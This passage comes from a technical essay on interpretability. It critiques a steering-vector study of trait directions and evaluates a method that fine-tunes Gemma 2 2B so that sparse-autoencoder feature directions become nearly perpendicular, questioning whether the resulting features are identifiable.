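Another of their experiments makes weak steering more plausible. They computed a second vector for each trait, the first principal component of the activations. For sentiment in Llama, this vector was 123 degrees from v, but their effects differed by a Cohen's d of only 0.19. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, and flipping it would, to first order, have reversed the vector's effect. The simplest explanation is that neither vector changed the sentiment score much.

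A further test compared the logits directly, using a perpendicular vector as long as v. Adding it moved the logits 54 to 105 per cent as far as steering with v did, so these vectors are not in the null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasize instead that the movement was only 0.47 to 0.73 times as large as when they replaced v with a random vector. But replacing v both removes v and adds another vector. If these two changes are equally large and perpendicular in logit space, the ratio is 1/√2, or about 0.71, even without a null space. All five ratios for Qwen lie between 0.67 and 0.73.

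When Venkatesh and Kurapath tested several kinds of prompt, Cohen's d between v and v + u reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. They attribute this to the higher variance of the classifier scores for these traits. But Cohen's d divides by the standard deviation, so a higher variance makes it smaller for a given difference in means.

A weaker version of their conclusion does hold: one trait score measured on a few prompts can't single out a direction. On a single prompt, the score determines only g·v to first order, which leaves 4,095 dimensions undetermined in Llama. Prompts with different gradients reduce that number, and the full list of logits reduces it much further, so the direction might not remain undetermined if we measured all the behaviour we could.

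### Fine-tuning a model around its features

Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, reduce interference between features by changing the model so that the dictionary's directions are almost perpendicular. Suppose later layers read feature k by taking the inner product of its direction fₖ with the activation. Adding δfⱼ to the activation then changes the reading for feature k by δ(fₖ·fⱼ), which is zero if the two directions are perpendicular. Miller and colleagues prove an upper bound on the average gap between an intervention's ideal, isolated effect and its real effect. The bound shrinks as the average squared inner product between directions shrinks.

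Interference between features can't disappear completely, because the dictionary for Gemma 2 2B has 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions. If the directions are unit vectors, the squared side effects of adding δ to one feature must sum to at least 27δ², averaged over the choice of feature. Each side effect can be tiny, but then the intervention isolates one feature only if tens of thousands of tiny changes don't affect later layers.

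The procedure has two steps:

1. Start from a pretrained SAE for the model's thirteenth layer, with 20 active features per token. Train it further on mathematics problems, with a penalty on the squared inner products between directions.
2. Freeze the dictionary, insert the SAE into the language model so that all information has to pass through it, and fine-tune the model and the SAE's encoder with LoRA.

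Miller and colleagues identified 12 features for male first names and tested interventions on them in 30 arithmetic word problems. They switched off the feature for the name in the problem and switched on another of the 12, for a total of 3,960 cases. The new name appeared in 74.9 per cent of answers with the strongest penalty and 62.2 per cent without a penalty. The old name almost always disappeared in both versions, and both solved about the same number of problems. In Llama 3.2 1B, the new name also appeared more often with stronger penalties.

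The evidence that the penalty reduces side effects is less consistent. One measure, how much of the original answer's wording survived the swap, was 0.773 with the strongest penalty and 0.763 with none, but only 0.746 and 0.730 with the two intermediate penalties. The arithmetic is also a lenient test, as Miller and colleagues acknowledge, because the answer doesn't depend on the name. The model with the strongest penalty also had only about two thirds as many active features as the one without a penalty, which may explain some of the improvement.

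Miller and colleagues suggest that this could lead to more identifiable features. They restate the coherence condition for unique codes, which with 20 active features requires the largest absolute cosine to be below 1/39, or about 0.026. This is barely possible, since the largest absolute cosine in any dictionary of this size is at least 0.020. But the penalty acts on the average squared cosine, which can be small even if some pairs are nearly parallel, and Miller and colleagues don't report the largest absolute cosine.

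Even if the condition held, it would make the codes unique but not the dictionary. Perpendicular directions stay perpendicular when rotated together, so the penalty favours no particular rotation, and sparsity would still have to determine the axes. Miller and colleagues observe that each feature they report has the same position in the dictionary at every penalty strength, but this may be because all the dictionaries for a given model started from the same pretrained SAE.

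The procedure therefore creates a new model instead of identifying the features of the original. In the new model, everything the later layers receive from layer 13 passes through at most 20 feature weights per token, so the features are units of the computation by design, with or without the penalty. Gemma 2 2B had no such bottleneck before fine-tuning, and its later layers may have used other directions.

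To show that the new model's features are identifiable, we would have to repeat the procedure from independently trained SAEs and get the same dictionary. To show that the features also belong to the original model, we would have to make the same swaps in that model, without fine-tuning. Explaining an existing model's behaviour requires this second result, but a developer willing to use the fine-tuned model may not need it.
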